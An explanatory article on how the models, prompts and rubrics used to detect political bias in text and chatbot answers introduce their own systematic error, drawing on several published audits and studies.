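# Meta-bias: systematic error from the models and prompts used to detect bias

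## What an automated bias audit measures and how its detector can be wrong

An automated bias audit uses software to measure how slanted or prejudiced a body of text is, such as a newspaper's coverage, the posts on a platform, or a chatbot's answers to political questions. The software is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It receives instructions and a text, and returns a label ("biased", "leans Republican") or a number. *Meta-bias* is systematic error in the audit that comes from the model, its instructions or the definition of bias it uses, rather than from the texts. If a model finds slant more readily in one party's arguments than in the other's, that tendency affects the audit's figures and can't be distinguished there from a real difference between the texts.

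The *detector* is the model or classifier that labels or scores the texts, also called a judge, grader or annotator. The *audited system* is the model, outlet or body of text whose bias the auditor wants to measure. The *detector prompt* is the full set of instructions, including any examples, the answer options and any information about where the text came from. It normally contains a *taxonomy*, which lists and defines the kinds of bias to look for, and a *rubric*, which gives the rules for turning the detector's findings into a label or score.

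Auditors use models mostly because there is too much text for people to read. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six language models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 election, and then had to sort them all as neutral, positive or negative. The audit in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) put 1,350 pairs of prompts to six models, which produced 16,200 answers. Anthropic describes its earlier manual method as "prohibitively labor-intensive" at such a scale. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, use models to label the top news stories of ten publishers every day for topic, tone and political lean. Models can also save money, but Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) note in *A Methodological Guide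 on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that manual work can still be cheaper for small jobs, once the hours spent learning the tools and tuning prompts are counted.

### One audit from start to finish

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge the same act differently depending on which country commits it. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios in which one country does something unlawful to another, leaving blanks for the names. They filled the blanks from 32 pairs of countries and then swapped the names, so that every prompt has a twin that differs only in which country is the aggressor and which is the target. Half of the pairs are in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half are controls, either invented countries or real ones without a recent dispute,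 such as France and Germany. They gave seven models four tasks (classify the act in law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor, defend the target), which came to 5,600 pairs of prompts.

The detector, Claude Opus 4.5, then received both prompts and both answers in each pair and compared them. It scored each pair from 0 to 3 in five categories: loaded wording, how serious the harm appears, depth of argument, consistency in applying legal standards, and who gets the blame. A 3 meant a difference such as reaching different legal conclusions from identical facts. The five scores add up to a total between 0 and 15. Detectors can be affected by which answer they see first, so Abboud and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. An audited model's Political Bias Index is its average score across its pairs.

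On the pairs in conflict or tension, the index ranged from 2.87 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. These scores mean little alone because two long answers always differ somehow, so as a last step Abboud and colleagues subtracted each model's score on the control pairs. The difference was above zero for all seven models, ranging from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

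Each of these steps involves a choice, and some of the choices change the result considerably. For instance, the rubric counts it as bias when a model refuses a task, or dismisses its scenario as factually wrong, for one country but not the other. That is defensible, but someone else might want to separate refusals from slanted analysis. Excluding the pairs that contain refusals lowers Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4.96 to 3.56. GPT-OSS-120B scores well partly because it refuses both versions of a task alike.

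Changing the detector affected the scores even more. When Abboud and colleagues rescored everything with GLM-4.7, a model from another family, the scores on the conflict and tension pairs rose by 1.52 to 2.17 points. The gap between the best and worst of the seven models had been 2.09 points. The order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order), but comparing one model's score from Claude with another's from GLM could easily put the two in the wrong order.

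An audit's result depends greatly on which answers it examines. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applied one method to two collections of answers. On about 500 test questions, some of them worded to provoke, the company's models showed moderate bias when the wording was emotionally charged. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of bias, partly because few people ask slanted political questions. Both findings can be right, because the first measures bias on a chosen set of test questions and the second measures how often bias appears in ordinary use. An auditor chooses which of these to measure before running the detector.

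### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A detector can make many mistakes without spoiling an audit, depending on how the mistakes are distributed. *Random error* varies in direction from one text to the next. Fang and colleagues trace it to ambiguous texts, inconsistent annotators and chance in how a model generates its output; for human coders, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds fatigue, lapses of attention and limited knowledge of the subject. If a detector rates texts on a scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right) and is a point too high as often as it is a point too low, its average over ten thousand texts will be about right.

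*Systematic error* shifts measurements in one direction. If a detector places every text half a point too far left, the average will be off by the same amount, however many texts it reads. Fang and colleagues write that such error can mislead "even in large samples".

With yes-or-no labels, random errors on individual texts can produce a systematic error in the reported rate of bias. Suppose 10% of texts are biased and a detector mislabels a random 15% of texts, with biased and unbiased texts equally likely to be mislabeled. It will wrongly clear 1.5% of all the texts and wrongly flag 13.5% of them, because there are nine times as many unbiased texts to mislabel. The audit will report a rate of 22%, which is 12 points too high, and it will be too high by about that much every time.

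*Differential error* is systematic error whose size differs between the groups or systems being compared. If the half-point push to the left affects every newspaper equally, the order of their scores and the gaps between them are still correct. But if it affects only tabloids, the auditor will find a difference between tabloids and broadsheets that comes partly or wholly from the detector. Differential error is the most serious kind for most bias audits because they are comparisons.

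Even a small detector error can matter. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory function on and off. Two detectors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Personalised answers were rated about 0.1 points more slanted on this seven-point scale. A detector that reacted even slightly to something incidental in personalised answers, such as a mention of the user's job, might produce an effect of that size. The project did not label the answers as personalised or not for the detectors, which removes the most obvious source of such an error, though clues in the answers could remain.

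### From the detector's mistakes to the reported rate

When a detector gives yes-or-no labels, two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of biased texts that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of unbiased texts that it leaves unflagged. Both are necessary because a detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%, and would give a bias rate of 100% for any set of texts.

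These definitions use the word "truly", but in practice auditors substitute *human reference labels* for the truth. People label a sample of the texts, and the auditor checks the detector against those labels. But people also err in consistent directions. Wang, Haider and colleagues observe that readers who find an article biased are implicitly treating their own opinions as the truth, and Fang and colleagues caution that even carefully made reference labels contain mistakes. A detector's sensitivity is therefore always measured against the judgments of a particular group of people.

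Given the two numbers, the rate that an audit will produce follows from a short formula:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The term before the plus sign represents the biased texts that the detector catches, and the term after it represents the unbiased texts that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to solve it for the true rate.

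*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect detector overstates low rates and understates high ones. The measured rate is correct only when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, that is 20%, so a true rate of 10% is measured as 12.5% and a true rate of 40% as 35%. Even a detector with the same error rates for every group therefore makes groups look more similar than they are. In this example, it shrinks a real difference of 30 percentage points to 22.5.

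When bias is rare, even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.1% and the detector catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. About half of its flags are false, and the measured rate is 90% too high. OpenAI's estimate of bias in real ChatGPT traffic is even lower, at most 0.01%. If that estimate is the share of answers that the grader flagged, then the grader wrongly flagged fewer than one answer in ten thousand, which is easier to achieve when most of the traffic has nothing to do with politics. The estimate alone doesn't show whether the flagged answers were really biased or how many biased answers the grader missed.

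### A nine-point gap between two identical groups

Now let the detector's error differ between groups. Take two sets of texts, A and B, which might be articles from two newspapers or answers from two chatbots. In each, exactly 10% of the texts are biased. The detector's sensitivity is 80% for both. Its specificity is 95% for A but only 85% for B, perhaps because B's writers have a blunter style that the detector confuses with slant. Then:

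- Group A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.125
- Group B: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.080 + 0.135 = 0.215

The auditor reports that 12.5% of A is biased and 21.5% of B, a gap of 9 points where none exists. Out of a thousand texts from each group, the detector correctly flags 80, but it also wrongly flags 45 in A and 135 in B, and the reported rates include both. Its overall accuracy of 89% across the two groups would not raise much suspicion. That is somewhat better than the accuracy of the detectors in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025), which were about 85% accurate and gave markedly different rates for the same texts.

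Collecting more texts makes things worse here, although it is the natural response to a surprising gap and is easy with a detector that costs pennies to run. The table gives the 95% confidence interval around the gap, the range that would contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions if chance in the selection of texts were the only source of error.

| Texts per group | Expected gap | 95% confidence interval | True gap |
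|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | −1.3 to 19.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 points | 5.7 to 12.3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9 points | 8.0 to 10.0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 9 points | 8.7 to 9.3 | 0 |

With a hundred texts from each group, the interval includes zero, and a careful auditor would call the result inconclusive. With a thousand or more, the interval excludes zero, which is the right answer, and narrows around a wrong one as the number of texts grows. Lee and colleagues likewise point out that an enormous test set removes only the uncertainty that comes from the test set. The uncertainty about the detector's error rates remains, and only more human-labelled texts can reduce it.

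A more accurate detector can produce a worse estimate if its errors fall mainly on one group. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 medical records from a drug trial, in which an annotator had to spot a side effect. They set the drug's true effect on the risk at 1.0 on the scale of their analysis. An annotator that flipped 15% of the labels at random led to an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and almost none among the others. It led to an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. A third, with 93.8% accuracy and its misses mainly among the other patients, led to 1.43. The same problem can arise in a bias audit, where the detector looks for slant instead of a side effect and the groups are political parties instead of patients.

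Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate speech detectors on 421 sentence templates, each repeated for seven groups with only the group's name changed. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Yet two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. The explanations the models gave with their labels suggest why. Hy4 Preview often classed a phrase about women as one person's dislike of another, even though it classed the same phrase as an attack on a group when it concerned, say, trans people. An auditor who used that model to compare how much hatred different groups receive online would report too little of it for women, and the model's overall score would not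 reveal the problem.

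## Deciding what counts as bias

Every bias audit depends on distinctions such as the one between attacking a group and disliking a person. The auditor makes most of these distinctions when writing the taxonomy and rubric, before the detector reads any text, and has no standard version to copy. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures could give quite different results from its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Washington Post each published an audit of chatbots between October 2025 and June 2026, and their definitions differ so much that the same behaviour could score well in one audit and badly in another.

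### Three definitions of political bias

Anthropic tests whether a model serves opposite sides equally well. It combined 150 topics in American politics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story, to make 1,350 pairs of requests. A pair might include one request to argue for a Republican health policy and another to argue for a Democratic one. The detector, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to the test's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the detector judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on creativity and execution, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy. A pair passes if the detector gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

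Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Llama 4 gave unequal answers in a third of the pairs, but these scores don't show which side got the worse answers.

Anthropic also reports how often models refuse (3% for Sonnet 4.5, 9% for Llama 4) and how often their answers acknowledge opposing perspectives. Opus 4.1 ranks first on opposing perspectives with 46%. Llama 4 ranks fourth with 31%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Llama 4 scored lowest of the six models on even-handedness by a wide margin and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. An auditor who had chosen opposing perspectives as the headline measure would have published a different ranking from the same experiment.

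OpenAI scores one answer at a time. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, each in five wordings that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the liberal extreme speaks of "racist border militarization" and the conservative one of a country "being invaded". The detector, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five things, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's political view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
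- *User escalation*: echoing the user's slant and making it stronger.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: leaving out legitimate viewpoints when the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer.
- *Political refusals*: declining a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models.

The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst results for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Most of the bias OpenAI found was personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search, so a model that picks slanted sources would not get a higher score for it.

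The two companies' definitions can lead to different judgments of a flattering chatbot. If it tells both liberals and conservatives that they are right, with equal eloquence, it can pass Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but OpenAI would penalise it for escalation on both sides.

The Washington Post used a simpler definition in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). It put political questions from an earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study to six models. A reporter marked phrases in the answers that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, then sorted each answer by whether it contained one, the other or both. The headline figures therefore come from a person rather than an automated detector. The Post also asked every question five times to see whether the answers were stable. It used a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, only to sort those repeats, and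 its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. These numbers measure how often answers were one-sided, not how far they leaned. A mild argument for higher taxes on the wealthy counts the same as a furious one. Headlines such as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* omit this distinction.

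### The Post's 30-word limit

The Post instructed every model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. That is enough for a position and a reason, and perhaps a short objection. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Post that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had used the same instructions but asked for longer answers.

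The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a rerun of the test on two of the six models. The first results were close to the Post's. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 62%, and without any of the Post's instructions it fell to 34%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% to 16.7% and then to 9.3%. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to matter, possibly because essays tend to argue for one side, but that difference was within the margin of error.

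The author then dropped the questions that pitted a mainstream view against a fringe one, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. Left-only answers fell to 15.8% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude. No answers changed at this step, so the choice of questions alone cut the measured bias for GPT-5.5 by more than half.

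The word limit is still legitimate. All six models faced it, and Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer, so balance was possible. A very short answer shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, which is useful to know if people read chatbots' answers in a hurry. But this finding is much narrower than "ChatGPT gives only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time", which is how most readers will have understood it.

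### One set of answers under four definitions

The definitions of bias don't explain every difference between the three audits. Grok 4 was even-handed on 96% of Anthropic's pairs, and Grok 4.3 gave one-sided left-leaning answers to 40% of the Post's questions, but these are different models, released at different times and answering different questions under different instructions. Similar scores can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers to the Post, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 4.8 scored 59.5% for opposing perspectives on claude.ai. These figures are close by coincidence, since many of Anthropic's prompts ask for one side's case and the Post's were open questions.

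To isolate the effect of a definition, the auditor has to keep the answers fixed and change only the rubric. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* did roughly this by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore the answers under stricter criteria. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 95, so they apparently describe the same 95 answers from each model.

| What counts as biased | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
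|---|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% | 15.8 |
| Any preference for the left-leaning side | 72.6% | 29.5% | 43.1 |
| Left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% | 51.6 |
| Solidly left | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5 |

GPT-5.5 is further left than Claude on every row, so that conclusion looks safe. How biased it appears depends almost entirely on the row. Nearly three quarters of its answers favour the left, but only one in ten takes a solidly left position, so a critic and a defender could truthfully report very different figures.

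The author added the third row because of a weakness in the second. One of the Post's questions asks whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Most conservatives would say they favour academic freedom too, but an answer that endorses it can count as a preference for the left. The rubric then counts the question's wording as bias in the model. Judging the overall position of an answer avoids some of this, but it gives the detector a vaguer task and leaves more room for its own leanings.

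### Choices inside a rubric

An auditor who has settled on a broad definition of bias still has to decide how strict to be. Anthropic observes that the more dimensions it considers, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed. Hardly any pair of answers would pass a test that required both to contain a word like "although" within their first ten words. But a test that only required them to be about the same length would miss cases where one answer was noticeably more persuasive than the other.

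A pass rate means little unless the reader knows how many dimensions the answers had to match on. Suppose that two good answers have a 95% chance of matching on any one dimension, and that the dimensions are independent. If the rubric requires a match on only one dimension, 95% of pairs pass. The pass rate falls to 86% with three dimensions, 77% with five, and 60% with ten. Real dimensions overlap, since an answer with better evidence is usually more persuasive too, so the pass rate would fall more slowly.

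The threshold for passing also affects the result. Anthropic converts the detector's probability into a pass or a fail at 0.5, which discards the difference between a pair at 0.51 and one at 0.99. Suppose one model's pairs all score 0.55, while another model has 90% of its pairs at 0.95 and the rest at 0.30. The first model passes on every pair and the second on 90%, but averaging the probabilities reverses their order, with 0.55 for the first and 0.885 for the second. The choice of 0.5 is also arbitrary. When Anthropic compared its own detector with GPT-5, which doesn't expose its probabilities, it lowered the threshold for opposing perspectives to 0.1 so that the two detectors' results would agree more closely.

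The measure of opposing perspectives also has an earlier cut-off. The detector rates each answer from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and according to Anthropic only a 4 or 5 counts. A persuasive essay with one fair concession would probably get a 2 or 3 and add nothing to the score, while an essay that buried its argument in caveats would add to it. Anthropic treats higher scores as better, but a model could reach 100% only by hedging heavily every time, even when the user asked for a persuasive essay.

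Refusals are hard to classify. Two refusals are literally "similarly helpful", so a model that declined every political request might score well if only even-handedness were measured. Anthropic guards against this by scoring refusals separately. OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal as bias even if the model refuses everyone alike, whereas Abboud and colleagues penalised refusals that depended on which country was the aggressor. Vague answers, which call an issue complex and stop there, are even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* mentions that GPT-5 sometimes graded such answers as even-handed when Claude did not.

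Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, argue for measuring avoidance and political lean separately. They first estimate how likely a model is to avoid a question, and then estimate its lean from the answers that remain. They doubt earlier claims of partisan bias because the untuned models in their study avoided ideological questions so often. Separating the two measures seems right for most audits. A refusal can be a serious fault, but counting it in a left-right score makes the score hard to interpret.

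Under some rubrics, no answer can reach the score that means "not biased". OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even those did not score zero. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline, and percentage improvements measured from it can mislead. If a model improves from 0.10 to 0.07 and the reference answers score 0.05, the model's score has fallen by 30%, but its excess over the reference answers has fallen by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02. Abboud and colleagues dealt with the same problem by subtracting each model's score on control pairs.

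The Post's scheme has labels for answers that take one side and answers that include both, but no obvious label for an answer that reports facts without supporting either side. Adding a middle option may not fix this. Wachter and colleagues cite research on human respondents in which a middle category such as "maybe" produced ambiguity instead of neutrality. An auditor who wants to distinguish neutral answers, undecided answers and refusals needs a label for each.

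The last step is to combine the scores. Abboud and colleagues add up the scores from five categories, so opposite legal conclusions from identical facts (3 points) count as much as slight differences in three categories. OpenAI has the detector produce the final score from the five axes. An answer that scores 0.5 on one axis and 0 on the others would get 0.1 if the detector averaged them and 0.5 if it took the highest score. Averaging over topics would also make Grok look more moderate than its answers are. The Decoder notes that Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, and these partly cancel on a left-right scale. Anthropic weights all its topics equally, though it suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to those the public cares about most. If the auditor publishes the separate scores, readers can recombine them.

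Rubrics also change between editions of a test, which makes trends hard to interpret. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The company's July document on Opus 5 warns that scores for older models differ from those in earlier documents because of "routine evaluation updates". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) later reported 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The article found no number of pairs, detector or margin of error for the figure. The models probably improved, but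 measuring by how much would require running the old and new models through the same version of the test. If the test still has 1,350 pairs, a model at 99% fails about 14 of them, which leaves little room to distinguish it from its successor.

### Unequal treatment, distance from the centre or departure from the facts

Behind these choices is a disagreement about what bias is, and better measurement won't settle it.

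Defining bias as unequal treatment is practical because the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer to any political question. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the treatment is unequal whichever side is right. The method works best when the two prompts are identical except for a name, as in the study by Abboud and colleagues. But political positions are rarely that symmetrical. There may be more evidence for one of them, in which case a model that represents the evidence accurately will write a stronger case for it and fail the test. Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* similarly objects that OpenAI's charged wordings change the question, so the two extremes might not deserve similar answers.

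A model can also treat both sides equally and still lean consistently toward one. A reader commenting on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* imagines a model that always mentions arguments from both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. Few people would call that neutral. This example is the best argument for defining bias as distance from a midpoint, because a user who asks which policy is better will act on the recommendation, not the arguments listed before it. The usual tool for measuring that distance is a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, for example, used the Political Compass Test, which places chatbots on a two-dimensional political map.

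The political midpoint is hard to find. The Post treated support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, which is fair in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries accept such systems. The American centre also moves, so a model whose answers stay the same will seem to drift when a party changes its position on tariffs. A score in the exact middle is ambiguous too, since a model can get it by being centrist on every question or by being far left on half of them and far right on the rest. Quizzes also force a model to make choices that users seldom ask for. In a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

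One way to locate the midpoint is to ask the public. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had 10,000 Americans judge whether chatbots' answers seemed slanted. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, hopes AI companies will adopt something similar, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. For now, such surveys cost too much to repeat regularly, and Hall doesn't think a model can yet predict people's perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys.

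Others define bias as departure from the facts. By this definition, a chatbot that gave equal space to both sides of whether vaccines cause autism would still be biased, and it would be a worse source. The Decoder objects to the Post's test on these grounds, because some of the right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The rerun's author similarly says that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans used to proudly cite the ample evidence for this. If the evidence favours one party's position, pushing a model back to the centre would introduce bias instead of removing it.

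This is persuasive for vaccines but much less so for the death penalty. Hall told Schaul that most political questions have no known true answer, so people have to bring their own values to the facts. Evidence about deterrence is relevant to the death penalty, but it doesn't settle whether the state should execute people. If the auditor also relies on the detector to supply the facts, the detector's factual errors about tariffs, for example, become part of the audit's definition of bias.

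Governments have not resolved the conflict either. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that a 2025 US executive order requires AI systems bought by the government to show both "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Where the evidence favours one side, a supplier may have to choose between them. The article also argues that OpenAI's test is about not validating users' opinions and has little to do with truth. This is fair, since none of the test's five axes measures whether an answer is correct.

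An auditor can start from the complaint that prompted the audit. If conservatives say that a chatbot writes them weak speeches, paired requests will test that directly. If the worry is that it nudges undecided voters, the auditor needs to measure the direction of the nudge, which a test of even-handedness doesn't do. If a newspaper is accused of misreporting crime figures, someone has to check the figures, because measuring balance won't show whether they are correct.

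Where possible, it also helps to ask the detector a less contested question than whether a text is biased. Wachter and colleagues had models respond freely to 105 political statements, then asked a detector only to rate how strongly each response agreed with its statement, on a four-step scale. A statistical model converted these ratings into left-right positions, giving more weight to statements that better separate liberal from conservative respondents. To calibrate it, they trained liberal and conservative versions of two language models as reference points. A detector's politics can probably distort a judgment of agreement less than a judgment of bias. The auditor still uses judgment in choosing the statements and the training texts for the liberal and conservative models, but other people can inspect and dispute those choices.

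## Writing the detector prompt

Two auditors who agree on a definition of bias can still get different results, because they may word their detector prompts differently. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for a simple task, sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for (a number, a place, a person and so on). GPT-4o mini got 80.8% right with the best prompt, which began "Examine the meaning of the question", and 54.6% with the worst, which began "If someone asks the following question". This 26-point gap would be hard to predict from reading the prompts.

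Rewording a prompt affects people's answers much less than models'. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models and ten human annotators the same sets of reworded instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of labels. When a model received an identical prompt five times, its answers agreed at 0.89. When the wording changed, agreement averaged 0.40 for the models and 0.80 for the human annotators. Some of the rewordings changed the meaning a little. For example, one prompt used "understandable" where its counterpart used "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds stricter. But the annotators worked from the same wordings, so this is unlikely to explain most of the difference between them and the models.

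The models were steadier when the criteria were concrete. Agreement was 0.69 on whether an answer follows from supplied evidence, but only 0.26 on the overall quality of a dialogue. "Is this text biased?" seems closer to the second question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. For most models, small changes to a prompt mainly affected texts that people also disagreed on. They then rewrote the vague instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and several recent models agreed with the humans almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't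 handle the longer rules.

Rules for borderline cases therefore deserve most of an auditor's effort. Nakamura and colleagues found that these rules mattered more than popular techniques such as giving the model a role ("you are an expert political scientist"). *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, similarly links stability to specialist terms and explicit instructions.

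Suppose the detector has to judge this invented passage: "The mayor's plan would cap rents for 4,000 families. Landlords called it theft." An auditor might write either of these prompts:

> A. The article below is from a left-wing website. Explain how it is biased, then rate its bias from 1 (mild) to 5 (extreme).

> B. Does the writer of the passage below take a side on rent control? Views that the writer attributes to other people do not count. Answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".

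Prompt A names a source, assumes that the passage is biased, has no score for an unbiased passage, and makes the detector argue that it is biased before rating it. It also leaves the detector to decide whether the landlords' opinion counts against the writer. Each of these can change the label.

### Naming the source

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested how party names affected four models that are now old, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The models classified 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Human coders had been given the same statements in an earlier experiment. Every model saw each statement in five versions. One named no party, and the others named the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. The change was small,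 as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran everything ten times and used each model's most common answer.

Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7. Adding the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9 points and made "negative" 17.2 points more likely. An auditor using these models to compare the Greens with the Freedom Party would have found a gap of about 30 points in statements labeled positive, even if the two manifestos were identical.

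The human coders had also reacted to party names, but only to those of the Greens and the Freedom Party. With the same statistical model for both, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for the language models. (That is much higher than 13.9, apparently because this version estimates the effect on a typical statement, whereas the lower figure also averages in statements that are too clear for a party name to matter.)

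One can defend the models here, because "modern and objective" is vague and knowing which party wrote it helps a reader guess what it means. If an auditor wants to know what a party intends, the party's name is legitimate evidence. But if the question is whether one party's texts are more hostile to immigrants than another's, including the name lets the party's reputation affect the measurement. The audit will then partly confirm whatever claims about the party were already in the detector's training data.

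A source's stated nationality can have an even larger effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement, often falsely, to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, or a language model.

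When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The largest drop was 6.2 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points could have been due to chance.

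The models' explanations suggest that this was not simply hostility to Chinese people. In some cases, the models seem to have judged whether a statement suited its supposed author instead of whether they agreed with it. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a statement supporting universal public health care at 95%, but 0% when its author was said to be American, on the grounds that it did not fit the American system. A detector that did the same in a bias audit might rate an article as more slanted merely because it was surprising for the newspaper that published it.

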